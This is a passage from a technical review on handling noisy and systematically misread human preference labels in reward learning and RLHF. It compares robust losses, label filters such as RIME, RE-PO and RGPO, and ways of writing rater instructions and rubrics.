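Its guarantees are also circular. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model learns the right preferences if the flip model is correct, and that the flip model converges to the right weights if the language model's preferences are correct. Neither proof covers training that starts with both wrong. This seems to be why the warm-up matters. With 20% of HH_Golden labels reversed, accuracy was 77 to 85% without the warm-up and 97 to 99% with it.

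### Why a shared misreading survives

All these losses rely on wrong labels conflicting with the pattern in the rest of the data. If most raters misread the task in the same way, their labels form the pattern, and the labels of raters who understood the task look like mistakes.

Suppose a misreading reverses the right answer on a certain group of pairs, and some share of the recorded labels on those pairs follows it. The table shows the reward gap that each loss would learn in favour of the wrong option, given unlimited labels, an assumed flip rate of 10% and, for R3M, a cap of 0.1:

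| Loss | 60% follow the misreading | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.94 |
| Label smoothing | 0.32 | 1.05 | 1.82 |
| Random-response term or unbiased | 0.51 | 1.95 | No limit |
| R3M | 2.64 | 3.66 | 5.24 |
| Sigmoid | No limit | No limit | No limit |

With every loss, the learned reward gap favours the wrong option. All the corrections except smoothing widen this gap, because they treat some or all of the dissenting labels as mistakes. Smoothing narrows it, but also narrows every gap that favours the correct option.

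A symmetric loss can help when only a minority of raters misread the task. In the earlier example with four clips of the Hopper robot, ordinary training put the wrong clip first once more than a third of raters had reversed the priorities. Smoothing and the unbiased loss do not change this threshold, because they rescale all the win rates in the same way. The sigmoid loss is lowest for the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels, which raises the threshold to one half.

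Estimating the flip rate from the labels doesn't help either when most raters misread the task. *RE-PO* checks each rater's labels against a model trained on all raters' labels, so it tends to favor the majority's reading, as the Dawid-Skene method does. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model can also lead the method to treat wrong labels as reliable.

FA-DPO can reverse labels, so it could in principle correct a misreading by estimating a flip probability above one half on the affected pairs, but the labels fit a probability below one half equally well. If $p$ is the probability that a rater with the intended reward prefers the first option, the earlier formula for flips predicts the same share of labels for that option when $p$ becomes $1-p$ and $\varepsilon_x$ becomes $1-\varepsilon_x$. Raters who want height and flip 10% of their labels produce the same data as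 raters who want distance and flip 90%. A developer who assumes that flips are rare will conclude that the raters want height. If the raters have misread the description, that conclusion is right about the raters but gives the robot the wrong goal.

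## Finding and down-weighting doubtful labels

A developer can also try to identify which labels are wrong, then drop them, reverse them or give them less weight. Nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the developer has to compare each label with something else: the reward model's prediction, labels on similar examples, other raters' labels, or a smaller set that people have checked carefully.

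### RIME's two thresholds

*RIME* filters labels while a simulated robot is learning. It extends PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm in which the robot explores on its own before raters compare any clips. Each time new labels arrive, RIME measures how far each label diverges from the reward model's prediction. For a clear preference, this Kullback-Leibler divergence is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the recorded label. It is the same number as the ordinary loss on that label. RIME then does one of three things:

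- It keeps the label if the divergence is below a lower threshold.
- It reverses the label if the divergence is above $3\ln 10$, or about 6.9, which means that the model gives the label a probability below 0.1%.
- It leaves the label out of this round of training if the divergence is in between.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose that no correct label has a loss above $\rho$. The model then gives every correct label a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so a wrong label gets at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, and its loss is at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho+\rho/2$. With $\rho = 0.1$, wrong labels have a loss of at least 2.35 and are easy to tell apart. RIME sets $\rho$ to the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous round and adds a margin:

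$$\tau = -\ln\rho+\tfrac12\rho+\beta_t s,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The margin makes the filter more lenient early on and when the robot's behaviour is changing.

The argument separates right from wrong labels only if $\rho$ is below $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The model must therefore already give the correct option a probability above 50% on every correctly labelled pair, which is unlikely when some pairs are close calls. In practice, the lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker, a walking task, where RIME drops labels that the model gives a probability below 38%. It settled at 0.71 on Button Press, a robot-arm task, where the cutoff is 49%. By the end of training, RIME thus drops most labels that the model gives a probability below 50%.

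Such a filter can go wrong early, when the reward model's predictions are still almost random. It may drop correct labels and train on wrong ones, which makes the next round of filtering worse. RIME therefore gives the reward model a warm start. While the robot explores, PEBBLE rewards it for reaching unfamiliar situations, and RIME trains the reward model to predict this exploration reward. Unfamiliarity has little to do with what raters want, so the warm start probably helps mainly by preventing the robot from losing what it learned while exploring. The table shows the effect of each part, averaged over five runs:

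| Version | Walker return, 10% flips | Walker return, 30% flips | Button Press success, 10% flips | Button Press success, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Filter only | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| Both | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

On Walker, the filter did little or no good without the warm start.

### How much RIME helps with random flips

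*RIME* tests its method on six tasks at flip rates from 10 to 30%. Averaged over these rates, the method raised the success rate over PEBBLE from 50 to 86% on Button Press and from 26 to 42% on Hammer, but it made no difference on Cheetah, a running task. At a 30% flip rate, it also beat several corrected losses. Success on Button Press was 28% with label smoothing and 71% with the sigmoid loss, which the paper calls mean absolute error. Dropping up to 30% of the labels, those with the largest losses, gave 74%.

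Even with its filter, RIME needs more labels when more of them are wrong. With 500 labels on Walker, its return was 909 at a 10% flip rate, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. At 30%, doubling the labels to 1,000 raised the return to 741. By the earlier rule of thumb, a 30% flip rate requires four times as many labels as a 10% rate, so it isn't surprising that doubling them recovered only part of the loss.

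Five students with no background in robotics each gave 100 labels to teach the Hopper robot to do backflips. Almost 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts. The robot still learned to do several backflips in a row, and RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If all the contradictions had been random flips, 100 labels would have been about as informative as four correct ones. Many were more likely close calls, or cases where the students had a different idea of a good backflip.

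### When errors follow a pattern

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested RIME on labeling errors that depend on the contents of the clips. It compared eight kinds of these errors with uniform flips on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, at error rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. Of the 24 comparisons at each rate, the content-dependent errors led to a lower return than uniform flips in 20 at 10%, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%.

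Errors were usually most harmful on pairs where the reward model was unsure. On Cheetah at a 40% error rate, RIME's return was 309 with uniform flips but only 2 with uncertainty-aware noise, and practically zero with a mixture of uncertainty-aware and similarity noise. One kind of noise was designed to evade detection by RIME by putting wrong labels where they would diverge least from the model's predictions. It was very harmful on Quadruped but less harmful than uniform flips on Walker.

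The fairest test of RIME is against PEBBLE, the same algorithm without the filter and the warm start. The table gives final returns at a 30% error rate, averaged over five runs, with RIME's first in each cell:

| Errors | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 473 / 466 | 363 / 535 | 313 / 130 |
| Similar clips | 381 / 399 | 517 / 361 | 214 / 136 |
| Large joint forces | 440 / 307 | 625 / 209 | 216 / 127 |
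| Model unsure | 182 / 322 | 498 / 280 | 195 / 146 |
| Similar clips and model unsure | 295 / 514 | 369 / 391 | 156 / 154 |

Seven kinds of patterned noise at four rates give 28 comparisons per task. RIME beat PEBBLE in 10 of them on Cheetah, 20 on Walker and 24 on Quadruped. Filtering still helped in most comparisons, but it did harm on Cheetah.

The paper's comparison is less favorable to RIME because it also includes RUNE and SURF, two more methods without a filter. It reports that RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, but the final returns in the paper's own tables give 81%, 50% and 28%.

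The result for uniform flips on Walker is also surprising, because RIME was designed to handle such errors. *RIME* had reported a return of 741, compared with 431 for PEBBLE with the same number of labels. In the later experiment, PEBBLE did better, with a return of 535 to RIME's 363. Returns varied widely between runs, so an average of five runs can be far from the true mean, and a developer shouldn't count on the original gain.

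The filter can miss patterned errors in two ways. First, the errors may fall on pairs where the model predicts only a small difference between the clips. If the model scores the correct clip 0.3 higher, a wrong label has a loss of 0.85. This is below the threshold of 0.97 that RIME reached on Walker, so RIME keeps the label. If the gap were 3, the loss would be 3.05 and RIME would drop the label.

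Wrong labels can also outnumber the correct ones on one kind of pair, so that the correct labels diverge from the model's predictions. The filter then starts to drop the correct labels, which strengthens the error further.

Patterned errors can do less harm than random ones. In another experiment, a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, acted as the rater for a task in which a cart balances a pole. It got 46% of labels wrong, but the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong preference does little harm. A developer therefore can't tell from the error rate alone how much harm the errors will do.

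### Comparing labels on similar examples

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proposes SelectiveRM, which checks a label against the predictions for similar answers as well as for the answer itself. It applies to answers that people rate one at a time. Matching the label of answer $i$ with the prediction for answer $j$ has the cost

$$c_{ij} = \lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j),$$

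where $z$ is a fixed vector that represents an answer's content, $r_i$ is the label, $\hat r_j$ is the prediction, and $\ell$ is a loss. The method looks for the cheapest way to match labels with predictions, but it has to match only a share κ of them. Labels that disagree with the predictions for all similar answers are expensive to match, so they drop out of training. The best κ is roughly one minus the share of wrong labels, which the developer has to estimate.

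On three datasets with artificially flipped labels, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error on clean test labels from 0.083 to 0.063, from 0.120 to 0.107 and from 0.089 to 0.057. A version that ignored similarity and only compared labels with predictions reached 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062, so most of the gain came from leaving some labels out. According to the paper, the method may fail if errors resemble a systematic pattern.

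The same paper reports an estimate from Cleanlab, an error-detection program, that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. This figure is probably misleading. The analysis covers 321,600 labelled answers, exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 comparisons, so it apparently treated each answer as good or bad on its own. The better of two bad answers would then look mislabelled even if the rater compared them correctly.

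Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, put all the preferred clips in one set and the others in a second, and train a network to represent each set by a single vector. The reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the preferred set's vector, so a few misplaced clips have little influence and the method doesn't need to judge individual labels. But if most raters have misread the task, the preferred set represents their misreading. Returns stayed stable at error rates up to 20%, while competing methods lost as much as 73% on some datasets. At 40%, all the methods got worse. The method also works with a fixed set of labels, whereas Rajaram and colleagues note that RIME needs new comparisons during training.

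### Estimating reliability during training

Methods for language models usually assign weights to labels instead of dropping them. RE-PO, by Cao and colleagues, estimates the probability that each label is correct from the current model and the rater's record:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k+(1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives label $i$, and $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of correct labels from rater $k$. The loss for the label is $-w_i\log p_i-(1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)$, so the label counts partly for one option and partly for the other. The estimate $\eta_k$ then moves towards the average $w_i$ of rater $k$'s labels. In the main experiments, it moved a tenth of the way with each batch of training data.

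If a rater has an estimated reliability of 90% and the model gives both options in a pair equal probability, the rater's label gets a weight of 0.9. If the model gives the label a probability of 10%, the weight is 0.5 and the label favors neither option. At 2%, the weight is 0.16, and the label counts mostly as evidence for the option the rater rejected. RE-PO reverses a label once $p_i$ falls below $1-\eta_k$, a threshold that is higher for less reliable raters.

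RE-PO also improved results for three training losses other than DPO, raising the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 1.3 to 4.7 percentage points across both language models, although label smoothing did better in two of the six cases. Cao and colleagues also tested the version with a separate rate for each rater on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified raters. This version raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B.

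Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's preference probabilities are already correct. In practice those probabilities are not correct, so a rater can get a low score either for making mistakes or for being right where the model is wrong. On MultiPref, a minority of raters ended up with clearly lower scores regardless of the starting value. Those raters kept disagreeing with the model, but their scores don't show whether they were careless.

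### Comparing raters with one another

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), by Huang and colleagues, compares raters with one another before training begins. It uses the Dawid-Skene method to estimate the true preference for each comparison and a reliability score for each rater, then drops comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie. For the rest, let $P$ be the share of votes for the first option, with each vote weighted by the rater's reliability and tie votes left out. The agreement score is

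$$s = 1+P\log_2 P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P),$$

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The method multiplies the loss on each comparison by $\tfrac12(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1)$, where λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement.

This weighting is mild. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88, a four-to-one vote 0.64 and a three-to-two vote 0.51, so even the most closely split comparisons have more than half the influence of unanimous ones.

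Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with three training losses and two language models on MultiPref and on a part of HelpSteer2 where raters had disagreed. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in all 12 combinations, but the gains ranged from 0.06 to 11.7 points. With Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, these versions of DPO reached the following win rates:

| Version | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
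| DPO with ordinary vote counting | 35.6% |
| Without the labels where raters were least confident | 36.1% |
| With agreement weights only | 35.8% |
| With reliability estimates only | 37.5% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% |

Most of the gain came from estimating the true preferences. One reason may be that the share of comparisons counted as ties, and so left out, rose from 12% to 29%. Removing close calls doesn't always help. In Metcalf and colleagues' experiments, simulated robots did worse on two of three tasks when trained only on the pairs with the most agreement. But DPO can't use ties anyway, and if close calls were kept, it would treat a narrow vote as a definite preference.

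RGPO's largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model worse. On HelpSteer2, the SimPO loss lowered Llama-3-8B's adjusted win rate from 30.3% to 28.6%, while RGPO raised it to 40.3%. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, started at 49.1% and got worse when trained on HelpSteer2 with any of the losses, including RGPO.

Reliability scores are also unreliable for raters who have labelled few comparisons. Huang and colleagues found that most MultiPref raters with scores below 0.4 had labelled very few, so a developer who dismissed everyone with a low score would mainly dismiss newcomers.

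### Checking labels with people and models together

People can check only a small part of a large dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used human checks to guide the two-stage filtering of 40 million pairs of chatbot answers from public datasets.

In the first stage, annotators checked a small set of labels under a detailed protocol, using search engines and language models. Language models then labelled further pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine labels and tested it on the human-checked ones. They then looked for pairs similar to those it got wrong to label next. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs.

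The second stage used no human labour. A label stayed if the best reward model from the first stage gave it a probability above 50%. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. The researchers also trained a second reward model only on human-checked labels. Another filter kept a label if this second model agreed with it and either the language models or the best reward model did too. In all, 26 million pairs remained.

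The resulting eight-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6%, which suggests that most of those labels had been wrong. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve performance.

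Most of the benefit depended on people. In a test of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. A further test compared ways of checking:

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for the pair | 1.1 |
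| Also the full protocol, with search engines and language models | 3.2 |

Each group of labels came from a different subset of the data, and the choice of subset alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be due to chance. Asking people to take a second quick look had little effect, but giving them guidance and tools made a clear difference.

### When the minority is right

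All these methods can remove the labels a developer most needs. Suppose ten people rate Hopper clips. The instructions say to put distance first, but only two raters do so, and the other eight put height first. The two readings conflict on a third of the pairs, nobody presses a wrong key, and the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern. If every rater starts with a reliability of 90%, RE-PO ends up rating the eight as 100% reliable and the two as 67% reliable. It also reverses the two raters' labels on the pairs where the readings conflict, though theirs are the only correct labels for those pairs.

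Ordinary training on these pairs would have learned a gap of 1.39 in favour of the wrong clip, but with RE-PO the gap keeps growing. If four of the ten raters had understood the instructions, the same updates would have ended up treating all ten raters as reliable. The majority's preference would still have prevailed, but the learned gaps would have reflected the disagreement.

RIME carries a similar risk over time. When raters mark down an agent that exploits the reward model, their labels contradict the model's confident predictions, so the filter may drop or even reverse these corrections. RIME's margin gives some protection when the agent's behaviour changes, but the margin shrinks during training, and raters' different readings of a task may conflict only once the agent is skilled.

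A set of human-checked labels makes this less likely because it gives the filter a reference other than the majority and the current model. But Skywork's method applies the judgement behind a small set of labels to millions of pairs, so an error in the annotators' guidelines would spread to those pairs too. A developer can test any filter by adding representative gold items, with their correct labels, to the data and counting how many it removes.

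### Filtering or buying more labels

These experiments compare filters with one another or with no filter, but not with spending the same money on repeat labels. The theory of random flips allows a rough comparison. Take a budget of 3,000 labels, and assume that raters would agree on every pair if nobody made a slip. The table shows how many correct labels the results would be worth:

| Flip rate | 3,000 pairs labelled once | The same, with a perfect filter | 1,000 pairs labelled three times, majority vote |
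|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,920 | 2,700 | 891 |
| 20% | 1,080 | 2,400 | 627 |
| 30% | 480 | 2,100 | 323 |

If mistakes are random and new pairs are easy to obtain, labelling new pairs is better than relabelling old ones. Filtering out doubtful labels helps most when the flip rate is high. At a 10% flip rate, even a perfect filter adds only about 40% to the value of the labels, and a real filter may cancel this gain by removing correct labels. At 30%, a perfect filter would more than quadruple their value, so even a mediocre one can be worthwhile.

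Repeat labels are the better use of money when pairs are scarce or expensive to produce, for example when experts have to write the prompts. They also help when mistakes cluster on pairs where the model is unsure, since a filter can't detect those mistakes. Methods such as RGPO need several labels on at least some pairs. The labels used for testing are also worth repeating, because mistakes in them make every method harder to judge.

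The two approaches can also be combined. Instead of dropping the labels that a filter flags, a developer can send those pairs to other raters. If the filter flags 1,500 of 10,000 labels, collecting two more labels for each flagged pair adds 3,000 labels, compared with 20,000 for relabelling every pair twice. The new raters may misread the task in the same way as the first ones, so someone who knows the intended reward should judge at least some of the flagged pairs.

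## Preventing and correcting misreadings of the task

The surest way to prevent a misreading is for the person who wants the behaviour to do the labelling. Christiano and colleagues did this for tasks that had no built-in reward, such as teaching a robot to do backflips. They could still have been wrong about the robot, but they couldn't misunderstand their own instructions. Doing your own labelling is practical for 900 comparisons but not for the 160,000 in a large dataset of chatbot answers. A developer who needs that many has to explain the intended reward to other people and repair the labels if those people misunderstand it.

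### The 2017 contractor instructions

For their other tasks, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors and wrote them a page or so of instructions. Most of the lines guard against a particular mistake:

| Instruction | Mistake it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Play the game for five minutes first | False beliefs about how the game works | Raters of simulated robots had nothing to play |
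| Judge only what happens in the clip | Judging the agent's decisions or prospects | People may do so anyway |
| Ignore how the agent got into its situation | Rewarding extra lives or a more advanced level | Nothing obvious |
| Apply a first priority, then a tiebreaker | Reversed or invented priorities | How close counts as "roughly tied" |
| Click "tie" if the clips look about the same | Inventing a difference | How small a difference to ignore |
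| Click "can't tell" if a clip is confusing | Guessing | Why the rater was confused |

According to the instructions, raters play for five minutes because short clips often don't show what a game is about. Playing also shows them what an action leads to, which a written description can get wrong. In the trial by Shaheen and colleagues, a few sentences about the ground were enough to change people's feedback, and participants had no way to test whether those sentences were true. Playing adds only five minutes to labelling that takes up to five hours per game.

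Because raters should judge only the clip, they should treat it as average play if the agent is already dead when it starts. If the clip might contain even one frame of the death, they should treat it as bad. Raters therefore penalize each death once, in the clip where it happens.

The robot instructions also define terms. Hopper's "center" is the joint closest to its pointy end. Without that definition, one rater might have followed the robot's foot and another its head. The instructions also rank moving left as worse than not moving. The Atari instructions are less specific. They list shooting an enemy ship as "good" and getting shot as "very bad", but each rater has to decide whether three hits make up for getting shot once.

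For a task in which a pendulum should point upwards, the instructions warn raters to expect many ties when it has fallen and many "can't tells" when it is off the screen. The system discards the "can't tells", but a developer could count them. If one kind of clip keeps confusing people, the task description probably doesn't cover it.

The instructions don't test whether the contractors understood them. They give one worked comparison, in which shooting a ship is better than getting shot, and most of the FAQ answers concern scheduling and server errors. A contractor who reversed the priorities for Hopper would have received no correction. Christiano and colleagues didn't compare versions of the text, so their results don't show how much any line helped.

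### Getting raters to answer the intended question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to get raters to judge clips by the rule the learning algorithm assumes. In most of the experiments, that rule was either partial return (the reward collected within the clip) or regret (how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available).

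Participants first learned a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. Players lose one point per move, or two on brick. Coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either event ends the game. Participants then compared pairs of clips, mostly three moves long. Because the researchers had taught everyone the points, they could calculate which clip each rule favoured.

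In the first study, participants saw each clip's partial return or its regret but were not told to use the number. A control group saw only the clips. Developers can't show these numbers in real labelling work, because the numbers come from the reward function they are trying to learn. The study tests how far people's labels can move at all.

The second study trained participants to apply a rule. They learned to calculate the quantity, labelled six pairs unaided, studied a worked example and then labelled two more sets of six with feedback. They were also told what not to do, such as choosing a van because it might score more later. The third study changed only the question above the clips. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

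Two follow-ups made the tasks harder. In one, participants trained on the delivery game and then labelled clips from a space game with different points. In the other, the delivery game contained tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Because the exits are random, regret can differ from a third rule, the change in expected return, which also counts where the van happens to end up. The question for this rule was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

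The table shows the share of labels that matched the target rule, and whether the learned reward led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels did:

| Intervention | Target rule | Raters (intervention / control) | Match, control | Match, intervention | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
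| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
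| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Showing people the quantity and training them on it both had statistically significant effects on their labels, except when people trained on regret and then switched games. Changing the question had a significant effect only for partial return. Without any intervention, people's labels fitted regret better than partial return in every experiment that compared the two. The 2017 instruction to judge only events in the clip therefore went against how people tend to label. The closest equivalent here, the question about immediate outcomes, raised the match with partial return by about ten points, but a third of the labels still did not match it.

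Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame fatigue for the failure of regret training in the new game. Participants trained on regret rated their difficulty focusing at 2.4 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return. They also felt less able to work out the quantity they were trained on. The control group's labels already fitted regret well, which left less room for improvement.

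Training on partial return produced a worse learned reward even though the raters followed the rule, probably because the randomly generated clips provided too few useful comparisons with clips that end early. Suppose the learned reward is too high by two points per move. Every three-move clip then gains six points, so comparing these clips with each other can't reveal the error, but comparing one with a clip that ends early can. The error matters because a move that should score −1 now scores +1, so the van gets the most reward by driving around forever. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one van reached the destination early, the learned rewards improved for every group.

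The significance levels overstate the strength of the evidence. The tests treat several hundred labels as independent observations, but in most of the experiments they came from nine or ten people per group, so one person with an unusual strategy supplied about a tenth of a group's data. The researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a statistical test. In the training study, the intervention groups also saw a different question from the control group, so the results don't isolate the effect of the lessons.

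The number of exclusions may be the most useful result for anyone who writes instructions. In the main training and question studies, the researchers removed 52 of 109 participants for failing a comprehension test or for preferring a clip that ended in the worst possible outcome, even though these people had just taken interactive lessons on a simple game. The researchers removed one of the 11 participants trained on regret, but nine of the 19 trained on partial return and nine of the 19 in the control group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

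### Whether the interventions change the preference

If a developer teaches people how to choose, the labels may no longer express what those people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn a reward function into a choice, not the reward function itself. For example, someone who believes that a coin adds one point and a sheep subtracts 50 can use those values to judge either what happened or how well the van drove.

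The interventions might also have simply taught participants the points better. The researchers answer that they kept data only from participants who had passed the comprehension test. They also argue that a group that understood the points better would fit both rules best, whereas in the three main studies each group fitted its own target rule best. In the follow-up with random tunnels, however, the group that saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?" fitted both rules better than the other groups did. That question may have helped people think about the task in general, but the similarity between the two rules could also explain the result.

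Participants didn't always agree with the rule they applied. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, those trained on partial return averaged 4.2 out of 7, while those trained on regret averaged 6.3 for their own rule. A label can follow the instructions and still differ from the rater's opinion. This is harmless if the algorithm interprets the label by the rule the rater used. The paper suggests collecting both kinds of label, since partial return labels show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and regret labels show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

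The reply is convincing for a reward that the researchers taught and could check, but none of the studies tested people who brought their own values to the task. If raters are asked what they find helpful in a chatbot's answer, a long training session might change their opinions as well as how they express them, and the developer would have no known reward to help tell the two effects apart.

### Clearer instructions and higher agreement

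Instructions for judging chatbots have to define vaguer ideas than distance or height. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test for reward models that judge answers about images. For each pair of long answers, three experts decided whether each answer was correct and which was better. The experts earned $250 an hour, so carelessness was probably not the main reason they disagreed in the pilot rounds. Some had marked down an answer over whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, even though the picture didn't show which it was.

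The revised instructions told the three experts to look for major errors, ignore debatable ones, and count serious omissions, such as describing a detailed picture only as a photo of a person. The share of unanimous judgements about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75. If the experts shared one standard and erred independently at rate $e$, all three would agree about correctness with probability $1-3e(1-e)$. The rise in unanimous correctness judgements would then correspond to a fall in the error rate from about 15% to 9%.

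The revision went through several pilots and changed several things at once, and Yasunaga and colleagues don't report a controlled comparison on the same answers. A narrower definition of error can also raise agreement by making one verdict more common. If three people ignored the answers and each marked a random 91% of them correct, all three would agree about 75% of the time.

The published instructions also contain a mistake. Under the heading of major errors, they define a reasoning error as "fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning and a consistent final answer", which describes a good answer. The experts presumably all guessed the intended meaning. If they had all taken the definition literally, they might have agreed just as often while marking down sound reasoning.

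Even raters who agree may have read the task differently. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, point out that two people judging whether one sentence follows from another can choose the same label while understanding the text differently. Likewise, two raters may both prefer a Hopper clip where the robot goes far and jumps high, one for the distance and the other for the height.

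Jayaweera and Dorr distinguish ambiguity in the text from gaps in the guidelines. In one of their examples, a commuter is halfway to the subway and then decides to walk. Whether this contradicts the statement that the commuter woke up and decided to walk depends on the moment in the story at which raters evaluate it. One extra line in the guidelines would settle that, but it would not resolve a truly ambiguous sentence. They add that there is no established method for telling from the labels whether a disagreement comes from the text or the guidelines.

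A developer can test revised instructions more directly by randomly assigning raters to the old or new version and giving both groups the same pairs with known answers. The pairs need to include some where the suspected readings lead to different answers. If agreement rises but accuracy on those pairs doesn't, the new instructions have probably made raters more consistent without correcting the misreading.

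### Rubrics and questions about features

A rubric replaces one broad question with a list of criteria. For *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked annotators with legal knowledge to write a rubric for each legal question, based on a reference answer and the task's requirements. A program or a language model scored candidate answers, and the researchers selected pairs whose scores clearly differed. A person then checked each pair against the rubric, and the researchers kept the 1,331 pairs on which the person and the automatic score agreed.

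In a double-blind check of 5% of these pairs (about 67), people agreed with one another about 80% of the time. That is modest for pairs that had already passed two filters, although the small sample makes the figure uncertain by roughly ten points either way. The filters also hide mistakes in the rubric. If the rubric omits something important, an annotator who notices may disagree with the automatic score, which removes the pair from the dataset. A rubric reduces differences between raters because its writer interprets the task for them, so a second expert should check it before anyone applies it.

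Raters can also say which features decided their choice. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had people compare mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, shape and smell. Besides choosing a mushroom, participants could state which version of each feature they preferred and describe the features that mattered. The reward model assigns each feature its own reward and adds them up. Its loss combines the ordinary comparison loss with the same kind of loss on single features:

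$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{examples}}+\beta\,L_{\text{features}}.$$

The best results came with $\beta = 0.5$. The method also creates new comparisons by assuming that any feature a person doesn't mention is irrelevant. Suppose someone prefers an option with features (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature. The method swaps the values of the second feature and adds a comparison in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1).

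Peng and colleagues tested this with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, who applied reward functions they had learned to read. The full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than ordinary labeling required, especially when only a few features mattered. People who gave descriptions did not take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration than those who only chose, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

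The study didn't look for misreadings, but the same questions could reveal them. A Hopper rater who keeps naming height has probably reversed the priorities, and a developer can see this after a handful of clips. A person should check the answers before they are used in training, because the automatic swaps can spread the mistake. In the earlier example of four Hopper clips, a height-first rater mislabels two of the six pairs. If the rater names only height, the program adds a copy of each pair with the distances swapped and the label unchanged. Swapping reverses which clip went further, so the label is right for exactly one of the two versions. The share of wrong labels rises from a third to a half, and distance loses all influence on the learned reward.

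### Inferring beliefs together with the reward

When the labels already exist, a developer can try to work out what the raters believed and correct for it. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, developed a method for doing this when people rate a robot's behaviour on a scale. Their example is a vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for avoiding the living room, and a program that assumes the owner does know wrongly infers that the owner dislikes a sensible route.

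The method has two unknowns. The weights $w$ set how much the person values each feature of a situation, and $\Theta$ contains the person's beliefs about what each action leads to. Together they determine $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability that the person would expect the robot to take action $a$ in situation $s$ if it behaved well. For a behaviour with $n$ steps, the predicted rating is

$$\hat\gamma = \gamma_{\max}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n},$$

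where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating. The rating is thus high if the robot does what the person would have expected at each step.

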